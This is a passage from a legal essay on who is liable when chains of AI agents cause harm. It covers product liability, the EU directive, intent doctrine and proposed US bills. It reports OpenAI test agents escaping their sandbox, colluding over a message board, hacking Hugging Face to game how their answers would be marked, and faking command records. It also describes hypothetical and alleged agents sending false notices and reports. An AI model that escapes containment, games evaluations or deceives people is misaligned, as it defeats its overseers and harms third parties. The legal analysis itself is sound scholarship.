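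The sponsors' section-by-section summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, lists four grounds for suing a developer: defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and a defective or unreasonably dangerous product. The bill-tracking website PolicyRisk adds that a violation of safety law would count as a defect and that courts could sometimes infer a defect from the incident. Contracts could not waive these rights or unreasonably limit liability, so developers could no longer rely on many of the caps in their terms of service.

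The bill would treat a deployer as a developer only if it substantially modified the AI system or intentionally misused it. If the manager did neither, and the developer was solvent and before the court, the court would have to dismiss the manager from the case. But if the developer was insolvent or out of the court's reach, the manager might have to pay in its place and then try to recover the money. This would protect the tenant if the developer went bankrupt, but it would be hard on a manager that had done nothing wrong.

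Durbin and Hawley define a deployer as someone who "uses or operates" an AI system. The manager plainly uses the orchestrator, but it is less clear whether it also uses a subagent it never knew existed. If it does, the manager could be liable in place of a bankrupt company it never knowingly dealt with.

The bill was still before the Senate Judiciary Committee in mid-2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports a bipartisan push by some senators to go further and impose civil and criminal liability on makers and users of advanced models.

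### When nobody chose the parts

Under the component parts doctrine, a component maker is liable if its component was defective and the defect caused the harm, as when a brake cable snaps. It can also be liable for a sound component if it took a substantial part in integrating the component into the finished product and the integration made that product defective.

Judge Conway applied this doctrine to Google in *Garcia*. Google had not released the app, but Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to its design and supplied specialised computing that the app needed to run. The judge found this enough for the claim to proceed. A similar argument could be made against the company that supplied the model inside the heating orchestrator, if its engineers had helped to adapt the model for controlling buildings. Selling access to a general-purpose model on standard terms would probably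 not be enough. In an earlier federal case in Florida, the court did not find substantial participation even though a company had worked with a car maker on seat design.

A company that assembles a finished product is liable for defects in any of its parts. In *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Company* (1964), California's Supreme Court held that a car maker could not escape strict liability by tracing the defect to another company's part. This is fair because an assembler can choose its suppliers, inspect their parts and require them by contract to share the cost of any claims.

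The doctrine, as Srinivasan points out, assumes that somebody chose fixed parts in advance, but an orchestrator chooses its subagents while the task is running. She asks whether the orchestrator's developer is the assembler even though it never specified which components to use. The developer wrote the software that chose them, but it never sold the resulting combination, which may have existed in one building for one evening. The manager started the process but sells no product. A court may therefore find no assembler in the usual sense.

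The tenant can avoid this problem by treating the orchestrator as a finished product. It exists to find and direct other software, so its design includes how it selects subagents and the instructions and permissions it gives them. A court would judge a tractor partly by how it handles with the equipment that farmers foreseeably attach to it, and the court could judge an orchestrator the same way.

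This approach works when the orchestrator gives a bad instruction, but less well when only the subagent is faulty. In *O'Neil v. Crane* (2012), California's Supreme Court held that companies that made valves and pumps for warships were generally not liable for asbestos in materials that other companies supplied. The US Supreme Court imposed a broader duty to warn in *Air and Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), a maritime case about similar equipment. The Court required a manufacturer to warn if its product needs a part that makes the combination dangerous, the manufacturer has reason to know this, and users are unlikely to realise the danger.

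An orchestrator that can control a boiler only through other software resembles the equipment in *DeVries*. But the manufacturers of that equipment could know that the required part was asbestos, while an orchestrator's developer may know only that some subagents will be unreliable. A warning that general would give the manager little useful information.

### Three claims over the frozen flat

The most natural complaint is that the orchestrator misread whether the flat was occupied. A mistake does not prove a defect, since no design prevents every error. The tenant might propose a design that asks a person when data is missing instead of assuming that nobody lives there. The malfunction rule that Ramakrishnan wants to bring into negligence already exists in product liability, so a jury could also infer a defect if this kind of accident usually results from one. The tenant would have to rule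 out other likely causes, such as an error in the occupancy records. If the records wrongly listed the flat as vacant, the orchestrator may have worked as well as any reasonable design could. The tenant would then have to sue the records' supplier, which would argue that it sold information rather than a product.

The tenant would argue that the subagent's developer is liable because the subagent should have checked the instruction before following it. The developer would reply that the subagent is like a valve, which is expected to close when somebody turns it, whatever the reason. That is a good defence for a simple valve, but it is weaker for a product that controls heating in whole buildings. Such a product will foreseeably receive some bad instructions in winter, and its developer can include a minimum temperature without knowing anything about the tenants.

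Courts have rejected the argument that safety is the customer's job. In *Bexiga v. Havir Manufacturing* (1972), a punch press without a guard crushed a worker's hand, and New Jersey's Supreme Court refused to let the manufacturer leave installing a safety device to the factory that bought the press. The subagent's developer could argue that owners sometimes need to turn heating off completely, for example after draining an empty building, but the software could ask for confirmation in those cases. The tenant's best product claim is probably that the subagent lacked frost protection. Such protection is already common in ordinary heating controls, costs little, and would have saved the pipes whatever caused the orchestrator's mistake.

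A claim that the manuals did not mention frost would be weaker, because sellers need not warn of obvious dangers and everyone knows that pipes freeze. The tenant would do better to argue that the orchestrator's developer should have warned that its software only estimates whether a flat is empty, using indirect signs such as low electricity use. The tenant must still show that the manager would have acted on the warning. Ramakrishnan notes that many courts make this easier through a "heeding presumption", which lets a claimant reach the jury with fairly weak evidence that someone would have followed an adequate warning.

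An orchestrator may be the only reader of a subagent's warnings. The subagent's developer could disclose on its agent card that it does not check occupancy, and the orchestrator could process the disclosure without passing it on to anyone at the firm. Sellers can sometimes satisfy their duty to warn by warning an intermediary, as drug makers usually do by warning the prescribing doctor. But a drug maker can rely on a doctor's training, while the subagent's developer knows almost nothing about the orchestrators that will read the card.

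### The European directive

In the EU, Directive 2024/2853 classifies software as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet, and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. If a state misses the deadline, claimants there generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company. Courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they may still be unable to treat software as a product.

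Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This test helps the tenant because the "person" need not be the customer. Courts must also consider whether the product can keep learning after release, and how it could foreseeably be affected by other products that people can be expected to connect to it.

That second factor fits orchestration well, but the rules on components fit less well. The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the manufacturer of the whole product if the component made that product defective and its connection to the product was within the manufacturer's control. A connection is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer made it, authorised it or consented to it. According to the directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, making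 a connection technically possible is not consent.

An orchestrator that finds a stranger's subagent through an open protocol may therefore connect two products without making one a component of the other. The tenant could still sue the subagent's developer, because the subagent is software and so is itself a product, but would have to show that the subagent was defective. If the orchestrator's developer had approved a list of subagents, the tenant could much more easily hold that developer liable for a defective one on the list.

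A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service counts as the manufacturer of the modified product. The manager might become a manufacturer by connecting an AI agent built for office paperwork to the boilers, since that could create a danger the developer had never assessed. Merely telling the orchestrator to cut the heating costs would not make the manager a manufacturer.

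The rules on evidence may help the tenant most. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it has, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product violated mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm in ordinary use.

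A court presumes causation if the claimant has proved a defect and the harm is typical of it. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the harm, is likely. The defendant can rebut these presumptions. A developer that kept no record of the messages its orchestrator sent the subagent would have nothing to disclose, but the lack of records would strengthen the tenant's argument that proof was too difficult.

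Only human beings can claim compensation under the directive. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and lost data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used even partly for them. The tenant could claim for the injury and for private belongings, including a laptop used partly for work, but not for work files lost with it. The management company could not claim for its burst pipes, nor could the neighbouring shop claim for its lost trade. A manufacturer can also avoid liability if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may limit this defence.

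In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems and let courts presume in some cases that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. A tenant in Europe suing the manager for carelessness would therefore still depend on national law and its ordinary rules of proof.

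### Ramakrishnan's objections

Ramakrishnan is open to courts treating AI systems as products, but argues that product liability can only supplement negligence, because it applies to sales and commercial distribution and a developer can cause great harm with a model it hasn't sold. For example, an employee might steal a carelessly stored model, or the developer might lend the model to an outside tester who turns out to be dangerous.

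In another of his examples, a developer keeps a model for its own use and has it advertise other products on message boards. The model encourages a man's delusions about his brother, and the man attacks the brother. The brother has no product liability claim, because the developer never distributed the model. People harmed by internal testing, as in the attack on Hugging Face, could lack a claim for the same reason.

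Releasing a model for anyone to download raises a similar difficulty. Ramakrishnan thinks the release might count as commercial distribution if the developer hoped to promote its other business, but almost certainly would not if the developer had no commercial motive. Courts could extend product liability to non-commercial releases, but that might also expose a hobbyist to liability for putting the model into a free app.

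Legislation can close part of this gap. Ramakrishnan doubts that legislatures will extend product liability beyond sale and distribution, but the EU directive already treats a company that develops a product for its own use as a manufacturer. The AI LEAD Act's definition of a developer would also include anyone who builds an AI system for their own commercial use. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. This protects hobbyists, but people injured by the software have no product claim against its developers.

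Ramakrishnan also worries that product liability draws jurors' attention to the finished product and away from the procedures behind it. Training produces a model's behaviour through automated trial and error, so developers do not write it line by line. Asking jurors about an "alternative design" is confusing if the model has a hidden tendency that better testing would have revealed. The question makes even less sense if an employee reviewing flagged accounts overlooked a dangerous user.

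A claimant can usually add a negligence claim, but Ramakrishnan doubts that this solves the problem. The jury hears all the evidence together, and courts often reject verdicts that seem inconsistent. In *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998), a California appeals court held that the company could not have been negligent in designing a vehicle whose design was not defective.

Catherine Sharkey, a law professor and prominent defender of product liability for AI, replies that claimants can use a developer's choices about training data and testing as evidence in a product claim. Her argument is persuasive in the heating case, because the missing temperature limit is part of the software's design and jurors can judge it without knowing how anyone tested the model. It would be less persuasive if the subagent's developer had ignored complaints about the manager's account, because the developer could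 then be at fault even if its software had no defects.

Another objection is that product liability law developed to protect consumers and may give too little protection to everyone else. Ramakrishnan cites *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), which arose from the Oklahoma City bombing. A federal appeals court dismissed the victims' claim against the maker of fertiliser that a third party had turned into a weapon, because they could not show that it was less safe than a farmer, rather than a bombing victim, would expect.

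The heating case involves a milder conflict of this kind. The manager is the customer and might accept software that occasionally turns off the wrong flat's heat if the savings are large enough, but the tenant would not. A test based on everyone's legitimate expectations of safety would avoid the conflict, and Ramakrishnan acknowledges that European law arguably has such a test. In the United States, the tenant would do better to rely on the risk-utility test, which lets jurors count the harm to tenants as well as the manager's savings.

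## Wrongs that require intent, and the Hugging Face attack

The tenant can win a claim for negligence or a defective product without showing that anybody wanted the heat to go off. But fraud, computer hacking and most other crimes require the wrongdoer to have had a particular state of mind. An orchestrator and its subagents can carry out every outward step of such a wrong while the people who set them to work know nothing about it.

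### What intent means

A claimant who sues for fraud usually has to prove that the defendant made a false statement about something important, knew it was false or did not care whether it was true, and meant the claimant to rely on it. The claimant must also have relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. In *Derry v Peek* (1889), the directors of a tramway company told investors that it had the right to use steam power. The company still needed official consent, which the directors honestly expected to get. The House of Lords held that the directors had not committed fraud because they believed their statement, even if they were careless in making it.

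Intent does not require malice. In *Garratt v. Dailey* (1955), a five-year-old boy in Washington state moved a chair as a woman was about to sit on it, and she broke her hip. The state's Supreme Court held that he acted intentionally if he knew with substantial certainty that she would try to sit where the chair had been, even if he wished her no harm.

Suppose the orchestrator's log recorded that the tenant was at home, a hard frost was coming and the pipes would freeze. A caretaker who turned off the heat knowing all this would have damaged the tenant's belongings intentionally. But nobody at the managing firm read the log, and courts have not yet treated a program's record of its reasoning as a person's knowledge.

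Criminal law usually requires a guilty state of mind because it punishes people as well as making them pay. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), a man collected spent bomb casings from an air force practice range and sold them for scrap, believing the air force had abandoned them. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the jury had not decided whether he knew he was taking somebody else's property. Legislatures make exceptions mainly for regulatory offences, such as selling contaminated food.

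A company has no mind of its own, so courts attribute its employees' state of mind to it. Since *New York Central v. United States* (1909), federal courts have held companies guilty of crimes that employees committed within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for the company's benefit. Courts can't do this if no employee had the state of mind the crime requires.

### A false notice to the tenant

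In a variant of the heating case, the manager's instructions forbid turning off the heat in an occupied flat, and the orchestrator correctly finds that the tenant is at home. It then has a messaging subagent tell the tenant that the city has condemned the flat and that everybody must leave by evening. The tenant spends $4,000 on a hotel before learning that the message is false. The employee who asked for lower heating costs knows nothing about the message.

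If she had written the message herself, the tenant would have a simple fraud claim against her and, through respondeat superior, against the firm. But she made no statement, and the developers know nothing about the building. The subagent received only a text to send. The orchestrator's log may show that it had checked the city's records and found no such order, but the orchestrator is not a legal person.

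The tenant could lose the whole claim because intent is missing. A hotel bill is a purely financial loss, and fraud law, unlike negligence law, routinely compensates such losses.

Courts have sometimes let a jury combine what several employees knew, as a federal appeals court did in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). In a 2010 case against the government contractor Science Applications International, another appeals court refused to let a jury find a knowing fraud by combining pieces of information that several employees held innocently. Neither approach would help the tenant, because no employee of the manager knew any part of the truth.

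In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide how to establish a state of mind when software had acted. After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, a trader's program sold at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange cancelled the trades, and to justify this it needed to show that the trader had known of the mistake. Most of the judges looked at what the programmer had known, from writing the program until the trades took place, and found no such knowledge. That method suits a program that follows fixed rules, as this one did. In the tenant's case, a court using it would find no intent to deceive, because no programmer decided that the orchestrator should deceive tenants.

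Ayres and Balkin, whose objective standard of care is discussed under vicarious liability, warn that rules based on intention could shield people who use AI systems from liability. One remedy they propose is for courts to ascribe intentions to the software by objective standards. A court would then treat the orchestrator's log much like a caretaker's diary, and the manager would be responsible for the deception.

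This seems reasonable if the tenant only wants the $4,000 back. It is a weaker reason to punish a firm where nobody lied. California already treats compensation and punishment separately for human employees. Under section 3294 of its Civil Code, an employer owes punitive damages for an employee's fraud only if somebody in senior management was also at fault, for example by approving the fraud or knowingly keeping on an unfit employee. A court could apply the same limit to software.

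Without such an extension, the tenant could try a claim for negligent misrepresentation, which succeeded against Air Canada. It was arguably careless to let software send official-sounding notices that no human had read. But many US states limit this tort to information that a business supplies to guide other people's business dealings, and a notice telling a tenant to leave their home does not fit that description well.

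### Using AI agents to do wrong on purpose

The outcome is different when somebody at the start of the chain wants the harm. In criminal law, an "innocent agent" is someone who unknowingly carries out a crime for a criminal. The criminal is guilty as if he or she had done the act personally.

In *R v Michael* (1840), a mother who wanted to kill her baby gave a nurse a bottle of laudanum, a form of opium, and said it was medicine. The nurse decided that the baby did not need it and left it on the mantelpiece. The nurse's five-year-old son later gave some to the baby, who died. The mother was guilty of murder, though she had not planned for the boy to give the laudanum and the nurse had not followed her instruction.

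Software is an even easier case than a child because a court can treat it as a tool, like a forged letter. Federal law also punishes anyone who "willfully causes" an act that would be a crime if they did it directly. If the manager's employee had told the orchestrator to get rid of the tenant with a false notice, her liability would not depend on how many subagents passed the message along or whether she could identify any of them.

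An employee who types "get that tenant out by Friday, and don't tell me how" is in a less certain position. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that drew on criminal law, the Supreme Court held that willful blindness can count as knowledge. The defendant must have believed that a fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided learning it. Her message is decent evidence of deliberate avoidance, but a prosecutor would also have to prove that she believed a lie or a threat was highly probable.

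The employee who asked only for lower heating costs had a lawful goal, so the guilty mind that the doctrine requires is missing. But if the firm found a false notice in December and let the same software keep writing to tenants, a second false notice in January would look less like an accident. Under *Derry v Peek*, not caring whether a statement is true is enough for fraud.

### What OpenAI's agents did in July 2026

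These rules are hard to apply to a real case from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could hack. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from attacking computers and had confined the models to an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Nobody had told them to leave it or enter another company's systems.

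Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the fullest account of the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They spent six days at OpenAI, which gave them about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the messages the agents had sent each other.

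OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant them to work alone. Each had to break into a practice target using one specified weakness, and the instructions made clear that no other method would count. The test designers estimated that 30 to 40 percent of the targets could not be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered they could leave messages for one another.

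About 1,200 agents communicated with each other, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test would mark their answers. They saw a risk that a marker would read their transcripts and reject improperly obtained answers. But OpenAI had not set up that check, so the answers they had already worked out would have earned full marks.

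Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their tasks. When the attack began, 533 agents were already active on the message board, and more than 90 percent of them soon took part. At least one refused, reasoning that another agent's actions were malicious. If 700 people had left such records, a prosecutor would have little trouble proving intent.

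The evidence has limits. The investigators relied heavily on other AI agents to read the transcripts, and those agents made mistakes. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained faked records of commands, though the fakes the investigators found were small experiments. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, and the agreed scope of the investigation did not cover whether its safeguards were adequate.

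### Who gave the orders

Deciding which company to sue is easier here than in the heating case, because OpenAI was both developer and deployer. It built the models, ran the agents for its own purposes and controlled the environment they escaped from. The harder questions are how the acts of 700 agents can be attributed to OpenAI, and whether anybody had the intent that some claims require.

There was no orchestrator in the usual sense. One agent began assigning work after it found the message board, and it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with this agent, often passed on by other agents. This agent played only a secondary part in the attack, which other agents coordinated by assigning participants to separate lines of work.

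OpenAI had not appointed any of these coordinators. The agents developed their own rules about who owned a job and who could veto a step, but followed them inconsistently. One agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when it received none.

Section 3.15 of the Restatement applies poorly to such a group, because its coordinators had no more authority than the agents they instructed. The group looks more like a conspiracy than a firm. The investigators note that some agents may have mistaken a coordinator's request for a genuine instruction. One OpenAI researcher told them that the agents' training had included collaborating with other agents in certain cases.

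A court would not need to work out who had instructed whom, because every agent was OpenAI's. If the 700 agents had belonged to 700 customers, it would. If the building manager's orchestrator found a similar message board and joined an attack on a utility company, the manager would not have ordered the attack, and the instruction would have come from a stranger's software. People who knowingly join a common plan can each be liable for all the harm it causes, but the manager would not have known about the plan.

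Even with a single company, it is debatable whether the attack fell within the agents' job. The restriction to one method resembles the omnibus company's card in *Limpus*, which did not protect the company. But OpenAI wanted an accurate measurement, which cheating spoils, and an employee who burgles an examiner's office to pass a company test is arguably serving only himself. The agents seem to me more like the omnibus driver than the burglar, because they had no careers to advance.

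 They were pursuing a score that OpenAI had set as their goal.

That would still leave the question of intent. California's attorney general calls the attack foreseeable, which does not mean that anyone at OpenAI planned it. The closest thing to a guilty state of mind may be recklessness, which means knowing of a serious risk and ignoring it. Wijk and colleagues report that in late June an agent gained full control of an internal OpenAI service, and that on 4 July heavy traffic from agents caused an outage there. OpenAI paused some tests, investigated, replaced the service and approved a restart on 7 July. The agents had a new message board by the next day. A charge of recklessness would depend on what the people who approved the restart understood about the earlier events.

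### Suits that do not depend on intent

The public authorities that have acted so far have mostly avoided the problem by relying on laws about business practices. In August 2026, a coalition of states wrote to OpenAI demanding that it stop the tests that led to the hacking until it could show that it could run them safely. Alabama, one of those states, then issued a subpoena. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) says that the state is investigating possible violations of its Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer protection laws.

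California opened a formal investigation the same month and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The state's law on advanced AI was of little use. KQED reports that it requires companies to report an incident to the state only if it kills or injures somebody or causes catastrophic harm, and that it excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running.

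On 16 November, California sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance. Both claims concern OpenAI's own conduct in running its tests and in what it told the public about them. The state therefore does not have to prove that the AI agents were OpenAI's employees or legal agents, or that anybody wanted them to attack.

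The Unfair Competition Law prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. "Fraudulent" has a wider meaning here than in *Derry v Peek*, because it covers any practice likely to deceive the public, whatever the company believed. The state alleges that OpenAI promised secure testing and constant oversight and provided neither. Intent could still matter under "unlawful", which lets a claimant base a claim on violations of other statutes. If the state relied on a hacking statute, it would presumably have to prove the state of mind that statute requires.

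A public nuisance is something that unreasonably interferes with the health, comfort or property of a considerable number of people, such as a polluted river or a blocked road. The state doesn't have to prove that the defendant wanted to harm anyone, but it may have to prove that the defendant knew of the danger. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes, and required proof that they had known of the danger. This may be why the complaint accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" developing advanced models without adequate safeguards. It is much easier to prove that OpenAI knew its models could hack than that it wanted them to hack Hugging Face.

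OpenAI could argue that nuisance law was not meant for this kind of case. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that public nuisance does not cover making and selling lawful products. But California's complaint is about an activity that reached into other people's computers, which is more like a factory leaking onto its neighbors' land than a company selling a product.

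The remedies reflect the suit's public purpose. The state wants a court to impose civil penalties and order OpenAI to change its practices and remove the danger. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from those practices.

The size of the penalties would depend on how the court counts violations. The Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 for each violation. The state says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the maximum would be $200,000, a small sum for OpenAI. Penalties can be far larger when a court counts misleading communications. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties counted that way against Johnson & Johnson for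 its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. Hugging Face would not receive any of the penalties OpenAI paid.

The other incidents matter because a court will not usually order a company to stop something that is already over. According to the California Attorney General, in the weeks before the attack OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. The complaint also describes similar intrusions into code databases, public information sites and foreign government databases that held health information. The Attorney General also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigation by handing over little more than public material and redacted messages.

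OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. Pusateri said OpenAI had since published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. Those measures could weaken the case for an injunction if they work. The point about other laboratories helps OpenAI less, because a whole industry can be careless, as in *The T.J. Hooper*.

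Four days before California sued, four nonprofit groups filed their own suit, which also covers other laboratories. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX as defendants. The groups seek only an injunction. Private claimants under this law must have lost money or property, which could be an obstacle for groups that no AI agent has attacked. But in 2023 California's Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to deal with a practice that threatens its mission.

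One incident on the groups' list closely resembles the false notice to the tenant. The groups allege that an AI agent submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police. A person who knowingly did that would commit an offence, but if nobody asked the agent to lie, there may be no one to charge.

### The gap in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main federal law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. For most intrusions, it applies to a person who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorization or goes beyond the access they have. Some of its offences cover people who cause damage recklessly, or even without fault, but only if they accessed the computer intentionally. A company that carelessly lets its software break into a computer has not clearly committed any of these offences.

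In 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program onto the early internet. He wanted it to spread unnoticed, but he misjudged how fast it would copy itself, and it crashed computers across the country. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a federal appeals court upheld his conviction because he had intended the unauthorised access, and the government did not have to prove that he intended the damage. OpenAI's position is different because it wanted its agents to stay inside the test environment.

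KQED asked Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, how the law would treat a foreign state that had deliberately carried out the same intrusion against a private company. Chaudhry said it would likely be a criminal violation of the Act and could lead to an indictment or sanctions.

A prosecutor could argue that the agents accessed Hugging Face intentionally and that their intent counts as OpenAI's. To accept this, a court would have to extend criminal liability from human employees to software, and courts generally resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that existing laws and regulations may not provide a clear-cut answer.

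Victims of hacking can also sue under the Act, usually only if they lost at least $5,000 in a year. But they too must prove a violation, and the Act expressly rules out claims for the negligent design of software, so Hugging Face would have difficulty using it against OpenAI for badly designed agents. An ordinary negligence claim would not require proof of intent, but OpenAI could argue that much of the loss was purely financial.

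### The Hawley-Murphy bill

On 30 September 2026, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI agents, where senators questioned researchers and legal scholars about developers' liability (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*). Its chairman, the Republican Josh Hawley, argued there for new AI rules. *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (Roll Call, 2026) describes his position as at odds with much of his party and the White House. By the next day, Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced a bill that would make operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, 2026).

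The most detailed summary of this AI Agent Accountability Act is *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report. At the hearing, the law professor Paul Ohm had said that existing law makes it hard to hold anyone responsible for what AI agents do, especially for computer crimes that no human intended. The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to deal with this problem.

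An operator would be liable if it knew that its AI agent would "recklessly" cause damage or loss by hacking. This still requires a guilty state of mind, but the operator would only have to know about the danger, not want the break-in. The building manager would probably not be liable if its heating orchestrator unexpectedly hacked a utility company, but it probably would be if the orchestrator had done so before and the manager kept using it unchanged.

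Under the bill, a developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its AI agent was capable of hacking and failed to take reasonable precautions against it. Developers of the most advanced models will rarely be able to dispute that they knew, because they test for this ability. OpenAI was measuring the agents' hacking ability when they escaped. A case would therefore depend on whether the developer's precautions were reasonable, which is essentially the question in a negligence claim. Under the bill, though, a victim could presumably recover financial losses that negligence law often excludes.

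The standard is harder to apply to developers that publish their models for anyone to download. Witnesses at the hearing discussed how users can strip the safety limits from such models. A court would have to decide whether a safeguard that users can remove is reasonable and, if not, whether anyone could lawfully publish a capable model.

The criminal side of the bill is more controversial than the civil side, because people seldom go to prison for what they should have known but didn't. There is some precedent in *United States v. Park* (1975), where the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a company warehouse, though he had not meant to break the law. But he was fined $250, whereas 葉 reports that Murphy wants executives to face possible jail time. A prison sentence would be easier to justify for an executive who had ignored earlier escapes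 than for one whose company had misjudged how strong its safeguards needed to be.

The bill also covers only hacking, so it would not apply if an orchestrator with a lawful goal had a subagent lie to a tenant about a condemned flat. The tenant would still have to find a person who knew the message was false, or bring a claim that does not require such knowledge.

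## Several companies in one chain: proof, shares and who finally pays

The tenant has to prove a case against each defendant separately. To hold the orchestrator's developer liable, the tenant must show that the developer was careless or sold a defective product, and that this carelessness or defect contributed to the burst pipes. Evidence that the subagent lacked frost protection does not help the tenant's case against the supplier of the occupancy records.

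In a civil case, the tenant has to show that each of these facts is more likely than not, that is, above 50 percent probable. Suppose one of three systems (the records, the orchestrator or the subagent) first misclassified the flat as empty, but nothing indicates which. The chance is one in three for each, so the tenant loses against all three companies, although one of their systems certainly made the error. If a log then rules out the subagent, the chance for each of the other two rises to one in two, which is still not enough.

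A court that treats everything the software did as the manager's own act does not need to know which system failed, so the uncertainty does not always help the manager. The missing proof matters if the court rejects that approach, if the manager cannot pay, or if the manager has paid and wants the developers to contribute.

### Records of what passed between the AI agents

Srinivasan considers missing records the central problem. The law can already hold several companies liable for the same harm, but someone has to show what each of them contributed. Without a record of the instructions and data passed at each handoff between AI agents, she argues, a claimant can hardly prove which agent caused the harm, and a court has no evidence for dividing the fault. She points to automated trading and networks of connected devices, where attempts to reconstruct how a failure spread have repeatedly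 fallen short.

She proposes three remedies:

- a log entry at every handoff, recording which AI agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which company built it;
- a verifiable identity for each AI agent that links it to its developer;
- an explicit rule for dividing liability when AI agents from different companies combine without a human's direct authorisation.

For the last of these, she suggests joint and several liability, liability divided in proportion to fault, or a presumption that the orchestrator's developer is mainly responsible unless it proves otherwise.

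Much of the technology exists. OpenTelemetry, an open-source software project, has published a common format for recording AI agents' actions and tool calls. The US standards agency NIST announced an initiative on AI agent standards in February 2026, with identity as a priority. Srinivasan finds that a law requiring companies to use such tools is still missing.

In the heating case, a handoff log would help show where the mistake began. If the orchestrator's message was "flat 12 is vacant, close the valve", the subagent did not make the original mistake. An earlier entry would show whether the records service had returned "vacant" or had returned nothing and the orchestrator had guessed. The tenant also has to prove that better testing would have prevented a bad guess, and the log would not show that.

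The presumption may be the most powerful of the three remedies, because it would work even if nobody had kept a log. An orchestrator's developer would have trouble rebutting it without records, and so would have a reason to keep them even if no regulator required it. But the orchestrator's developer might have to pay for the mistakes of a subagent whose own developer kept poor records.

### From a record to a legal cause

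Even good records need interpretation. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes a method called the Operational Agency Graph, a diagram whose nodes are the people, companies and AI agents involved in a harm. Arrows between them represent commands, design choices or the creation of a new AI agent, and each arrow has a weight, such as heavy, moderate or light.

Three features of the AI agent help to determine the weights. The goal its makers gave it is evidence of their intent, its ability to predict outcomes is evidence of what they could foresee, and its safeguards are evidence of how much care they took. The purpose is to trace the agent's behaviour back to people and companies.

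In the main hypothetical, a user asks an orchestrator called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. CreatorBot creates several ScraperBots, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The arrow from the developer to CreatorBot is heavy if internal documents show that the developer rewarded fast data collection above legal compliance, that its own tests had revealed the copying, and that its only safeguard was a simple list of blocked sites. CreatorBot's ability to create ScraperBots without telling the user also counts against the developer.

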